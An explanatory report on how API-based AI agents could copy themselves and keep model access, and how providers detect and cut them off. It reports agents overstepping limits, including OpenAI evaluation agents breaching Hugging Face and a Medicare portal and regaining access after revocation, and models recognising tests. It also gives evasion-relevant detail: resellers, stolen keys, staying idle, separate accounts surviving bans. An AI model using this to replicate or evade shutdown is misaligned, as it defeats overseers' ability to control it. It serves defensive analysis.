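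Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost even with caching. They describe input as growing exponentially, but if each call adds a similar amount of text, input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as in the set-up calculation. That still makes long tasks expensive. In the cached example on Opus 5.5, output is half the cost because the price for reading stored text is now lower. At the older rate of a tenth of the normal input price, input would again cost more than output.

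The cost of a task is hard to know in advance. The most expensive of an agent's four attempts at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models' predictions of their own token use, made before starting, had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real figures, and every model's predictions were too low. An agent that checks its balance before making a copy is therefore likely to set aside too little.

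A failed attempt can cost more than a successful one. On problems that none of the models solved, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on problems that all of them solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. An agent that cannot get an account approved might likewise spend more credit on failed attempts than it would have needed to set up a working copy.

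The cost of running a copy also depends on its scaffold. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that its best scaffold used about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed to reach the same success rate. Scaffold copying reproduces the scaffold exactly, so copies of a token-efficient agent also start out efficient.

### How well agents carry out the steps

*Personality Self-Replicators* says that setting up a copy is technically trivial for current models. Models had more difficulty in AISI's tests, although those tests cover more than this kind of copying requires.

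AISI designed RepliBench by listing the abilities an agent would need to replicate on the open internet, then dividing each into parts small enough to test. This produced 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks (a caption in the same post gives 86). In one, the agent has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and get past simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to pass a simple identity check with fabricated documents. Others test whether it can deploy copies across a network and keep control of the machines afterwards. The agents worked in an isolated environment, mostly with imitations of outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers.

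The April 2025 post reports results for seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. That may be the right measure for a persistent agent with plenty of credit, but not for one that loses its account after a single failed sign-up.

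The models did well at using hosting companies' websites, choosing a suitable server and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at the identity check. AISI expected that result to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mentions identity checks among the skills that RepliBench covers but gives no separate score for them, so the 2025 failure is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do.

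The Trends Report describes a rise in success rates from under 5% to over 60% in a little over two years, based on 11 of the 20 evaluations. In summer 2025, the five best models were still strongest at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines that ran them.

An agent that averages 60% on separate tasks may still have a low chance of completing the whole job. If it had a 60% chance at each of the six steps and could not retry, it would complete all six less than 5% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real agents can often retry and some steps are much easier than others. AISI also points out that a real replicator would have to carry out several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

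AISI's weak deployment scores are probably too pessimistic for an API-based agent that copies only its scaffold. AISI's main deployment test includes serving weights, which such an agent can skip. AISI also reports that models struggled to build lasting agent deployments from scratch, but an OpenClaw agent can use a public installer. The models' difficulty staying online is more relevant. Bau Lab's agents have repaired their own browsers after a restart and logged back in to a mail service after it failed, but they did so on machines and accounts that people had given them.

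AISI intended RepliBench partly as a way to show that a model is safe, on the reasoning that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate. That reasoning holds for weight copying, but for an API-based agent, only failures at the steps it needs are reassuring.

According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions. Simulated services leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. But some failures show unwillingness rather than inability, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or left out parts of a task that seemed unethical.

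Newer models have probably surpassed the 2025 scores, but as of late November 2026 AISI's *Blog* listed no new RepliBench results. It did list an April 2026 experiment in which the Institute ran OpenClaw inside one of its own isolated environments. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and worked out part of its recent research. If agents can recognise a test that easily, their behaviour in any future RepliBench round would be a weaker guide to what they would do elsewhere.

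Other groups have tested the complete sequence, though their tests included the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude Opus 4 completed the sequence in 6% of attempts and the newer Opus 4.6 in 81%. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that in Anthropic's experiments with household devices, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security.

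Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His objection is a good reason not to treat a laboratory network as a forecast, but it is weaker against the narrower finding that current models can link the technical steps together when the defences are weak. An API-based agent has fewer such steps to link, but it also has to find an account it can keep using to pay for its model, and neither experiment tested that.

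## Getting access: accounts, identity checks, keys and credit

BobClaw's copy at DigitalOcean could have reached its model through Alice's account, its own account or somebody else's. Whose account a copy uses determines who pays for it, whom the provider can contact about it, and whether it keeps running after the original loses its account.

| Source of access | Who pays the provider | Whom the provider has identified | Can the copy outlive the original's account? |
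|---|---|---|---|
| The original's key | The original's owner | The owner | No |
| Another key on the same account | The owner | The owner | No, but it can outlive the first key |
| A new account that the agent opens | Whoever funds the payment method | The person in the sign-up details, who may not exist | Yes |
| A person who supplies a key | That person | That person | Yes |
| A reseller | The reseller, which charges the copy | The reseller, or the names on its accounts | Yes, as long as the reseller has access to sell |
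| Stolen credentials | The victim | The victim | Yes, until the victim or the provider notices |

Using Alice's account is the easiest option, because she has already passed whatever checks the provider makes. But under Google's *Billing* rules for its Gemini models, every key on a billing account stops working at once when the prepaid credit reaches zero, so a copy that uses up the credit also stops the original. If Alice has switched on automatic top-ups, both agents keep running and Google keeps charging her card, up to any limit she has set.

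A willing helper is harder for a provider to guard against. People who want a self-supporting agent to succeed, as the developers of Conway apparently did, can open an account in their own names and pass every check truthfully. But the provider then knows whom to ask about the agent's behaviour, which it would not if the agent had opened the account itself with invented details.

### What every customer has to provide

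The basic requirements are light. OpenAI no longer asks for a phone number when someone opens an account. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, it verifies a phone number when a customer generates their first API key, but not for later keys. An agent that can log in to Alice's account can therefore create a separate key for its copy without another phone check.

Google asks new paying customers for their country, contact details and a payment method, and usually for at least $10 in advance. Customers without a billing account can use some models for free, with lower limits. A copy of an agent could do simple work this way, but it could not use the advanced models that Google reserves for paying customers.

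Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, most models are available by default to any account that has the right permissions and, for models sold through its marketplace, a valid payment method. For Anthropic's models, first-time customers usually also have to submit a form that describes their intended use and gives a website, which can be a personal portfolio or a GitHub page. AWS grants access as soon as they submit the form, so a person probably doesn't read the answers first.

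A program can submit that form and accept a model's terms without anyone opening a web page. Among these companies' arrangements, this comes closest to software buying its own model access. But the AWS account and its payment method must already exist, so the program is spending money that somebody else made available.

OpenAI also requires its customers to be in a country it supports. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it excludes companies that are more than 50% owned by firms based in regions it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. These rules don't limit how many agents a permitted customer can run.

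### Spending tiers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each limit how much a customer can spend in a month and raise the limit as the customer becomes better established. The table gives the standard limits from OpenAI's *Rate limits* as of November 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* as of December 2026, and Google's rules.

| Provider | First standard paid tier, per month | Highest standard tier, per month | What the highest tier requires |
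|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 | $200,000 | $500 in total credit purchases |
| Anthropic | $500 | $200,000 | A good usage history, as judged by Anthropic |
| Google | $250 | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first one |

A customer can move up a tier at OpenAI just by buying more credit. Google also requires a wait of three days for its middle tier and 30 days for its highest, and it occasionally refuses an upgrade even when the customer qualifies. Anthropic may place a new customer in an "Evaluation" tier, with limits below those in the table, to guard against fraud. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, customers can't pay to move up, but those who use at least half of their current limits can ask for higher ones.

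OpenAI has made its largest usage allowance much easier to reach. Under earlier rules, quoted in *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer had to pay $1,000 and wait at least 30 days for a limit of $10,000 a month. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Rate limits* had no waiting period and gave customers who had paid $1,000 a limit of $200,000. Two months later, the same limit required only $500 in payments. A waiting period can inconvenience an honest business, but it gives the provider a month to notice unusual activity before a new account can run many agents.

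### How many copies fit in one account

Usage limits apply to the customer, so giving each copy of an agent its own key adds no capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic set them for a whole organisation, meaning a customer's account with all its users and keys. Google limits request rates for each project (a subdivision of an account) but adds up spending across the billing account.

At the prices given in the previous section, an idle copy on Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about $65 a month, or about $13 with prompt caching. The cap on Anthropic's $500 tier could therefore cover 7 idle copies without caching or 38 with it. One busy copy on Claude Opus 5.5, at $7.92 an hour with caching, would use up the $500 in 63 hours. A customer in the $200,000 tier could run about 15,500 idle copies with caching, or 35 busy ones around the clock.

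Limits on the number of requests matter much less. Anthropic's $500 tier allows 4,000 requests a minute on Opus 5.5, while the busy copy makes only three or four. Both companies also restrict how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. A population of copies that followed this advice could still double every 26 minutes, until it reached another limit or ran out of credit.

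Owners can set much tighter limits themselves. Alice could put BobClaw in its own workspace, Anthropic's name for a subdivision of an account, and cap that workspace's spending at $20 a month. Any copy that inherited the key would share the $20. This protects her from an unexpected bill as long as the agent can't log in and change the limit. Anthropic warns that a spending limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some kinds of use, including sessions of the agents it hosts for customers. The organisation's overall limit still applies to them.

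### Where identity checks begin

OpenAI and Anthropic verify customers' identities only for some uses. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require a check before giving a customer access to certain products, features or models. An individual has to photograph an original government identity document and may have to take a selfie. A business may have to supply official documents, which OpenAI can compare with company or tax records. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

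Anthropic's checks are similar. The August 2026 version of its *Identity verification on Claude* describes introducing them for "a few use cases", including certain capabilities and routine checks on the platform. The company Persona carries out the verification. Customers need a physical document and a phone with a camera, and those who fail can try again or ask Anthropic to review the case.

An agent has no identity document or face to show, and in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests no model passed even a simple simulated identity check. A person could complete the check for an agent, but OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, so a hundred verified accounts would need a hundred people. Without such a rule, one person with enough phone numbers and payment methods could open all hundred. The rule seems to have become stricter, since a developer quoted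 below reported that OpenAI originally allowed one verification per document every 90 days.

A verified customer can still run as many copies of an agent as the spending cap allows. An identity check shows who is responsible for an account, which helps a provider or the police investigate afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the account pays for one agent or ten thousand.

OpenAI's strictest conditions apply more to how a model is used than to the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists rate limits for the company's most capable general model from the $500 tier upwards, though OpenAI warns elsewhere that a listed rate limit doesn't guarantee access. The model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, a restriction that followed the July attack on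 the AI company Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing.

Other customers who want OpenAI's models to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests can apply to the Daybreak programme. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy off it. Members lose access if they switch off the required security settings. Organisations go through a separate approval process. To use the special model GPT-6 Cyber through the API, they must also send their requests from approved network addresses.

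Two of these measures would directly obstruct a copied agent. BobClaw could copy Alice's passwords to another server, but not the secret in her hardware key. And if Alice's organisation had access to GPT-6 Cyber, her API key wouldn't work for that model from a server whose address wasn't on the list. But Daybreak's restrictions would do little to limit replication in general, because an agent that answers a shop's mail can replicate using an ordinary account and model.

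### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the best public evidence of how well providers' checks work at scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms prohibited this use, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

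| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted to learn from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, control of computers, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

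Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, so each must have averaged thousands of exchanges. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered the campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The companies got access through commercial resellers, which Anthropic calls proxy services. The resellers spread their customers' requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

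This is strong evidence that the checks of the time didn't prevent people from opening thousands of accounts under false pretences. Minimum payments would not have prevented it either. At OpenAI's current minimum of $5, someone opening 20,000 accounts would have to buy $100,000 of credit, all of which they could spend on model use.

The traffic would also have been enough for a substantial population of agents. The 16.5 million exchanges are about as many calls as 115 busy copies would make in 30 days. Spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, that is about 690 calls per account, which a busy copy would use in three and a half hours and an idle one in two weeks.

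But the disclosure doesn't show that an AI agent can do the same. Well-funded companies paid for these campaigns, and human-run businesses managed the accounts. Their staff could presumably deal with phone checks, arrange payments and find new ways to get access when old ones were blocked. An agent trying to support its copies would need to do this work itself or pay somebody else to. Anthropic gives no figures for how long individual accounts lasted, so it's unclear whether a copy with only one account could have kept it for a day or a month.

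The numbers warrant some caution because Anthropic competes with the three companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It also didn't publish the underlying records, though it says it attributed each campaign with high confidence and that other firms corroborated some of its findings. The claim that a large reseller market exists depends less on the attribution, since the accounts would have been fraudulent whoever the final customers were.

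Resellers probably matter most for replication. A copy that buys from one doesn't have to pass the provider's checks or open a new account each time the provider closes one, because the reseller does both. But the copy then depends on a business that could raise its price, pass requests to a cheaper model or disappear with the money. The reseller also depends on the provider for every token it sells.

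Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Its figures therefore reflect the checks in place before February 2026, and the same campaign might be harder to run now.

### Stolen keys and stolen access for resale

Some people resell access that belongs to somebody else. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia, accusing it of using API keys stolen from paying customers to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and of selling the access to others. In February 2025 Microsoft named alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The people in this case allegedly wanted to generate prohibited images, but a stolen key would work equally well for an agent trying to copy itself.

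Spending tiers limit how much a stolen key could be worth. A key from a new paying customer at Google can be used to spend at most about $10 in any ten minutes and $250 in a month. A key from a customer in Google's highest tier can be used to spend up to $200 in ten minutes, which would use up a $20,000 monthly cap in less than 17 hours. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a key from a customer in the highest tier could in principle be used to spend up to $200,000 in a month. These are upper limits, because the customer's own use counts towards the same total and prepaid credit may run out first.

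Stolen access is likely to last longer if the thief spends less. An idle copy on Sonnet 5.5 with caching, which costs 43 cents a day, could go unnoticed on a large company's bill for months. A few dozen busy copies would use up the highest tier's allowance within the month, and the company's own programs would then stop working too. Copies on stolen keys would therefore have to stay few on each account or keep finding new victims. A business with sensible limits on each project would lose less, because the thief could spend only up to that project's limit.

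Identity checks do almost nothing to prevent the use of stolen keys, because the keys' owners have already passed them honestly. A rule that keys work only from approved network addresses, like the one for GPT-6 Cyber, is more relevant to theft. It would inconvenience customers whose programs move between servers, so it's easier to justify for a dangerous model than for every email agent.

### Stricter customer checks and their costs

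Providers could verify the identity of every API customer, as banks do, instead of only those who want certain models or features. Combined with OpenAI's rule of one account per person, this would make it much harder for one agent or reseller to collect thousands of accounts. It would work better if providers acted together, because a customer refused by one company can apply to another. Anthropic already shares technical evidence of fraud with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and argues that no company can solve the problem alone.

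OpenAI requires additional identification for Daybreak but doesn't expect it to prevent all misuse, even combined with its other safeguards. If identity checks were universal, an agent that could no longer open accounts itself could still use willing helpers or stolen accounts, and both would become more valuable to it.

The most immediate objection to identity checks is privacy. When Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about how their data would be stored and used. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that customers were being asked for still more biometric data, which could be sold or stolen if a verification company went bankrupt or was hacked. Anthropic says it uses the information only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, never to train models, and that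 Persona, its verification company, holds the documents and selfies. This addresses misuse by Anthropic, but not the developer's fear of a breach at the verification company, which could expose facial data that customers can't change as they would a password.

Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and rejects digital identity cards, so someone without a passport or another suitable physical document may be unable to qualify. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another forum post, a paying customer says their valid document was accepted but they were then refused access, with no explanation or second attempt. One angry post doesn't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which staff can't override a result or explain a particular decision.

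Identity checks can also cut customers off by mistake. OpenAI has apologised for a fault in its verification process that removed some individual Daybreak members' access. They then had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A similar error could stop the service of a business that relies on an API. Providers would have to pay for reviews and appeals too, and would probably lose some honest customers who gave up halfway.

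As a compromise, providers could require identity documents only from customers who spend more than a certain amount. With a threshold of $500 a month, an anonymous customer could still run 38 idle copies on Sonnet 5.5 with caching, but running 10,000 copies would take more than 260 accounts. Most hobbyists would never have to show a document. The resellers that Anthropic described could presumably manage that many accounts, so the threshold would hinder an agent acting alone more than an organised business.

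### Identifying agents to other services

Customer checks identify the person behind an account, but agents could also have identifiers of their own. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving identifiers to particular instances of AI systems, such as one chat session, and making information about each instance available to those who deal with it. They thought the case for this was strongest where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people. A copy that rents a server or opens an API account would be making payments.

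An identifier could help a hosting company or a model provider find out who was responsible for an agent before serving it. It could also reveal copies, if each instance needed its own. But a text-only identifier would be copied with the rest of BobClaw's files, so BobClaw and its copy would present the same one. To tell them apart, the issuer would have to tie the identifier to something that isn't copied with the files, such as the secret in a hardware key. That is practical for a company with its own machines, but awkward for a hobbyist whose agent runs on a rented server.

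The larger weakness is that an agent, or whoever runs it, could omit the identifier and pose as an ordinary customer. Identifiers would restrain such agents only if services refused unidentified software, which would require a reliable way to tell software from people. A service might end up asking everyone for documents, which would bring back the objections to stricter customer checks. A permanent identifier would also let companies track Alice's agent across services and learn a good deal about Alice.

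Short-lived identifiers that reveal only that some person is accountable for the agent would reduce the tracking, but a trustworthy issuer would have to provide them and revoke them when an agent misbehaved. They would add little in BobClaw's case, because DigitalOcean already knows that the login belongs to Alice. They would be more useful against a copy that had its own money and used an invented name, but only if the hosting company was willing to turn away a paying customer.

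## How providers detect copies and cut them off

A copy that has found an account has to keep its access, because it sends the provider a request each time it decides what to do next, and the provider can refuse. To stop the copies, the provider must first notice them among its ordinary customers and then decide how much of its service to close.

### What a provider can see

The provider receives everything the scaffold puts in the prompt. Anyone at the provider who read BobClaw's prompts would learn its name, its duties, and much of what it had done that day.

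The copying itself also appears in the API traffic. When BobClaw set up its second instance at DigitalOcean, its model presumably wrote the commands for each step. Those commands left the model provider's servers as text, so the provider could in principle have recognised the copying as it happened.

Customers with something to hide often reveal it in their prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banning accounts whose users had disguised their location but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports on their own operation.

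The provider also records each request's key, time, token count and network address, along with the payment method behind the account. Anthropic used such records to attribute the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used details attached to the requests to identify particular researchers. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

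With a copy of BobClaw running at DigitalOcean, Alice's provider would see requests on her key from two network addresses, two sets of half-hourly wake-ups, and prompts that begin with the same text. These records are not unusual, because a company that runs one program on two servers produces the same ones. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes such an agent as, by default, "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls".

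Several arrangements limit what a provider can see. For example, some business customers have no-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and replies after answering. The provider can still check each request automatically as it arrives and still has billing records, but it can't search past conversations for signs of copying.

When a customer uses Claude through a cloud platform such as AWS, the platform has the payment details and account history, so Anthropic may know much less about the customer than if it billed them directly. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

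Resellers pool many customers' requests, which hides individual customers from the provider almost completely. If the provider closes one of a reseller's accounts, it may cut off customers who have nothing to do with the copy.

Each provider also sees only the activity on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such threats seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Other companies can supply missing information. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam business in Cambodia.

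### From one key to the whole service

Suppose there are twelve instances of BobClaw, including the original. Five use Alice's first API key, and three use a second key on her account. Two use accounts under other names that charge her card. One buys access from a reseller, and one uses a key from a friend of Alice's. The table shows what happens if the provider acts at each of four levels.

| What the provider blocks | Instances that stop | Instances that continue | Who else may lose service |
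|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first key | 5 | 7 | Her other programs that use the key |
| Alice's account | 8 | 4 | Everyone who shares the account |
| Every account that charges her card | 10 | 2 | Anyone else who pays with the card |
| A type of behaviour, across the service | Up to 12 | Any that the filter misses | Customers whose agents behave the same way |

If the provider revokes the first key, all five instances that use it will fail at their next request, whichever machines they run on. The busy copy in the earlier examples, which makes 200 evenly spaced calls an hour, would stop within 18 seconds. The idle copy would stop the next time it woke, within half an hour.

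Sharing a key removes much of the protection that copies would otherwise give one another. Suppose a provider has a one-in-five chance of closing any given account each week. If ten copies have ten unrelated accounts, the chance that all ten lose access in the same week is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten share one key, the chance is one in five. It may be higher, because ten copies generate more traffic on the key and are easier to notice. Separate accounts are less independent than this calculation assumes if one agent opened them all with the same card or from the same server.

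When a provider revokes a copy's API key, the copy's files stay intact, so a person with a new key can restart it. The agent can't plan a way to regain access, because it needs the model to plan. Only ordinary code in the scaffold can still act, for example by switching to a second provider listed in its settings.

Closing an account is more thorough, but it may also stop legitimate work. If Alice's account belongs to her employer, her colleagues' programs stop along with the eight BobClaws. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports of companies losing access to Claude across a whole organisation. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the risk follows from many users sharing one account.

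OpenAI often closes groups of linked accounts. Its reports on influence operations describe banning "clusters" of accounts that it connected through their content, language and behaviour. This could stop copies that have separate accounts if the provider finds what connects them. In the BobClaw example, the card connects ten instances but doesn't lead to the friend's account or the reseller.

A filter on behaviour works regardless of who owns an account. Google says its measures against misuse include classifiers (programs that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable), protections within the Gemini model and disabling malicious accounts. A provider could train a classifier to recognise a model's instructions for copying its own agent, or train the model to refuse to write them. Either would prevent new copies on any account, including the reseller's. The twelve existing BobClaws could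 still answer mail, because they need to write those instructions only when they copy themselves again.

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests a broader measure, in which providers instruct their models to detect when OpenClaw agents are involved. That could stop all twelve, but it would also affect OpenClaw users who have never made a copy, so a provider would have good reason to reserve it for an emergency.

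### Malicious programs with a built-in key

Some malicious programs carry an API key and call a commercial model while they run. They are much simpler than OpenClaw agents but depend on a provider in the same way.

Google found the malware PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. Its author had built in a Gemini API key so that the program could use the model to rewrite its code and make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. It also tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. One version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program but keep the key. Successive rewrites could therefore look quite different, but they would all lose access to Gemini if Google revoked that key.

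Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for code that called Gemini. Google then disabled what it calls the "assets" behind the program, which Red Hot Cyber, a trade publication, describes as API keys and their associated projects. Google also used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and train the model to refuse such requests.

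PROMPTFLUX was experimental, and Google judged that it couldn't yet break into a victim's device. Revoking its key would have ended the rewriting, but probably not the copying, since ordinary code can copy a file to a drive without a model. An API-based agent loses more when its key is revoked, because its model makes every decision. The case shows that revocation affects every version of such a program, but not how quickly a provider revokes a key, because Google doesn't say when it disabled this one.

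A second program, PROMPTSTEAL, was already in use against Ukraine. Google attributes it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, and says it was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program used the model to generate commands for collecting documents and system information. The model was an open-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, which the program reached through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen keys. Although the model was open-weight, the attackers still depended on a provider because they didn't run it themselves.

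*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a wider search by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for the recognisable patterns of different providers' keys and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless software with a leaked key in it, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. To find the malicious ones, the researchers also searched for built-in prompts and used a language model to judge their purpose.

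The same kind of search works on public code. GitHub scans public repositories for keys and alerts the companies that issued them, which can then revoke the keys. If Alice backed up BobClaw's settings to a public repository by mistake, the provider might revoke her key after a scan like this, cutting off both BobClaws before a stranger had spent much of her credit. But the scan wouldn't find a key on a private server, and neither would the SentinelLABS search, which covers only files that somebody has uploaded.

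### How many accounts providers close

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The January 2026 edition gave 1.45 million for the previous six months, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 for the six months before that. The distillation campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, a number Anthropic would ban in a little over nine hours at the 2026 rate.

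These totals combine many kinds of case. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported places and violations of its terms among the reasons for a ban. The figures don't separate API customers from people who use the chat service, or show how long the accounts had been open. A copy would find it hard to get started on a new account if most bans came within minutes of sign-up, but it could do a lot of work first if they usually came after a month.

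Some of the bans are mistakes. Customers appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, about 11%. In the previous six months it had reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, about 3%. It may have started banning more innocent customers, or become more willing to reverse bans. The 42,000 reversals are a minimum count of the mistakes, since some wrongly banned customers would have moved to another service instead of appealing.

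OpenAI reports on its investigations instead of the total number of bans. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Such investigations can look for connections that a check on one account would miss, but some operations last a long time. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes an October 2026 report in which OpenAI linked an Iranian operation to nearly 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT throughout, they kept some form of access for more than a year.

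### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI have detailed public timelines. Both involved agents that the company itself was running for internal evaluation or research, so neither shows how long it would take to find a copy on a customer's account.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
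| OpenAI connected it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to identification | 9 days from the start | Up to 55 days |
| Time from access to notification | 9 days from the start | 84 days |

Staff had seen warning signs well before the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials for it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

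The revocation on 5 July closed one route, but the agents soon resumed their tasks. The same could happen to a provider that revokes a stolen key without learning how the copies got it or whether they have others.

OpenAI took longer to recognise what its agents had done outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

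In the Australian case, an agent researching public spending on medicine got into a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible 29 days later. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes this delay to staff checking that inbox only once a day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

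In some ways the agents in the Hugging Face case should have been easier to trace than a customer's copy, because OpenAI owned the machines, had records of the runs and didn't have to identify a customer behind a reseller or a false name. But the agents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. It tested part of that claim by running its review system on records from the incident, but only after it knew what had happened. It has since promised faster responses. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

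Delays of this length would help idle copies more than busy ones. A busy copy on a $500 Anthropic account would reach the spending cap long before a nine-day investigation ended. An idle copy on Sonnet 5.5 with caching would spend less than $4 in nine days and about $24 in 55 days.

### Four ways to shut an agent down

The provider isn't the only company that can stop a copy. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes four main routes and the weaknesses of each.

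| Route | When it works best | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The host closes the agent's server | The agent is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary hosting company | Hidden servers, or a distributed network with no company in charge |
| The model provider refuses its requests | Only a few advanced models can run a long-lasting agent | The agent can change models or disguise its requests |
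| Financial companies cut off its money | The agent pays by card | Cryptocurrency, especially if the agent can move to new tokens quickly |
| Someone uses a security flaw to disable its scaffold | Many agents run the same flawed software | Developers repair the flaws |

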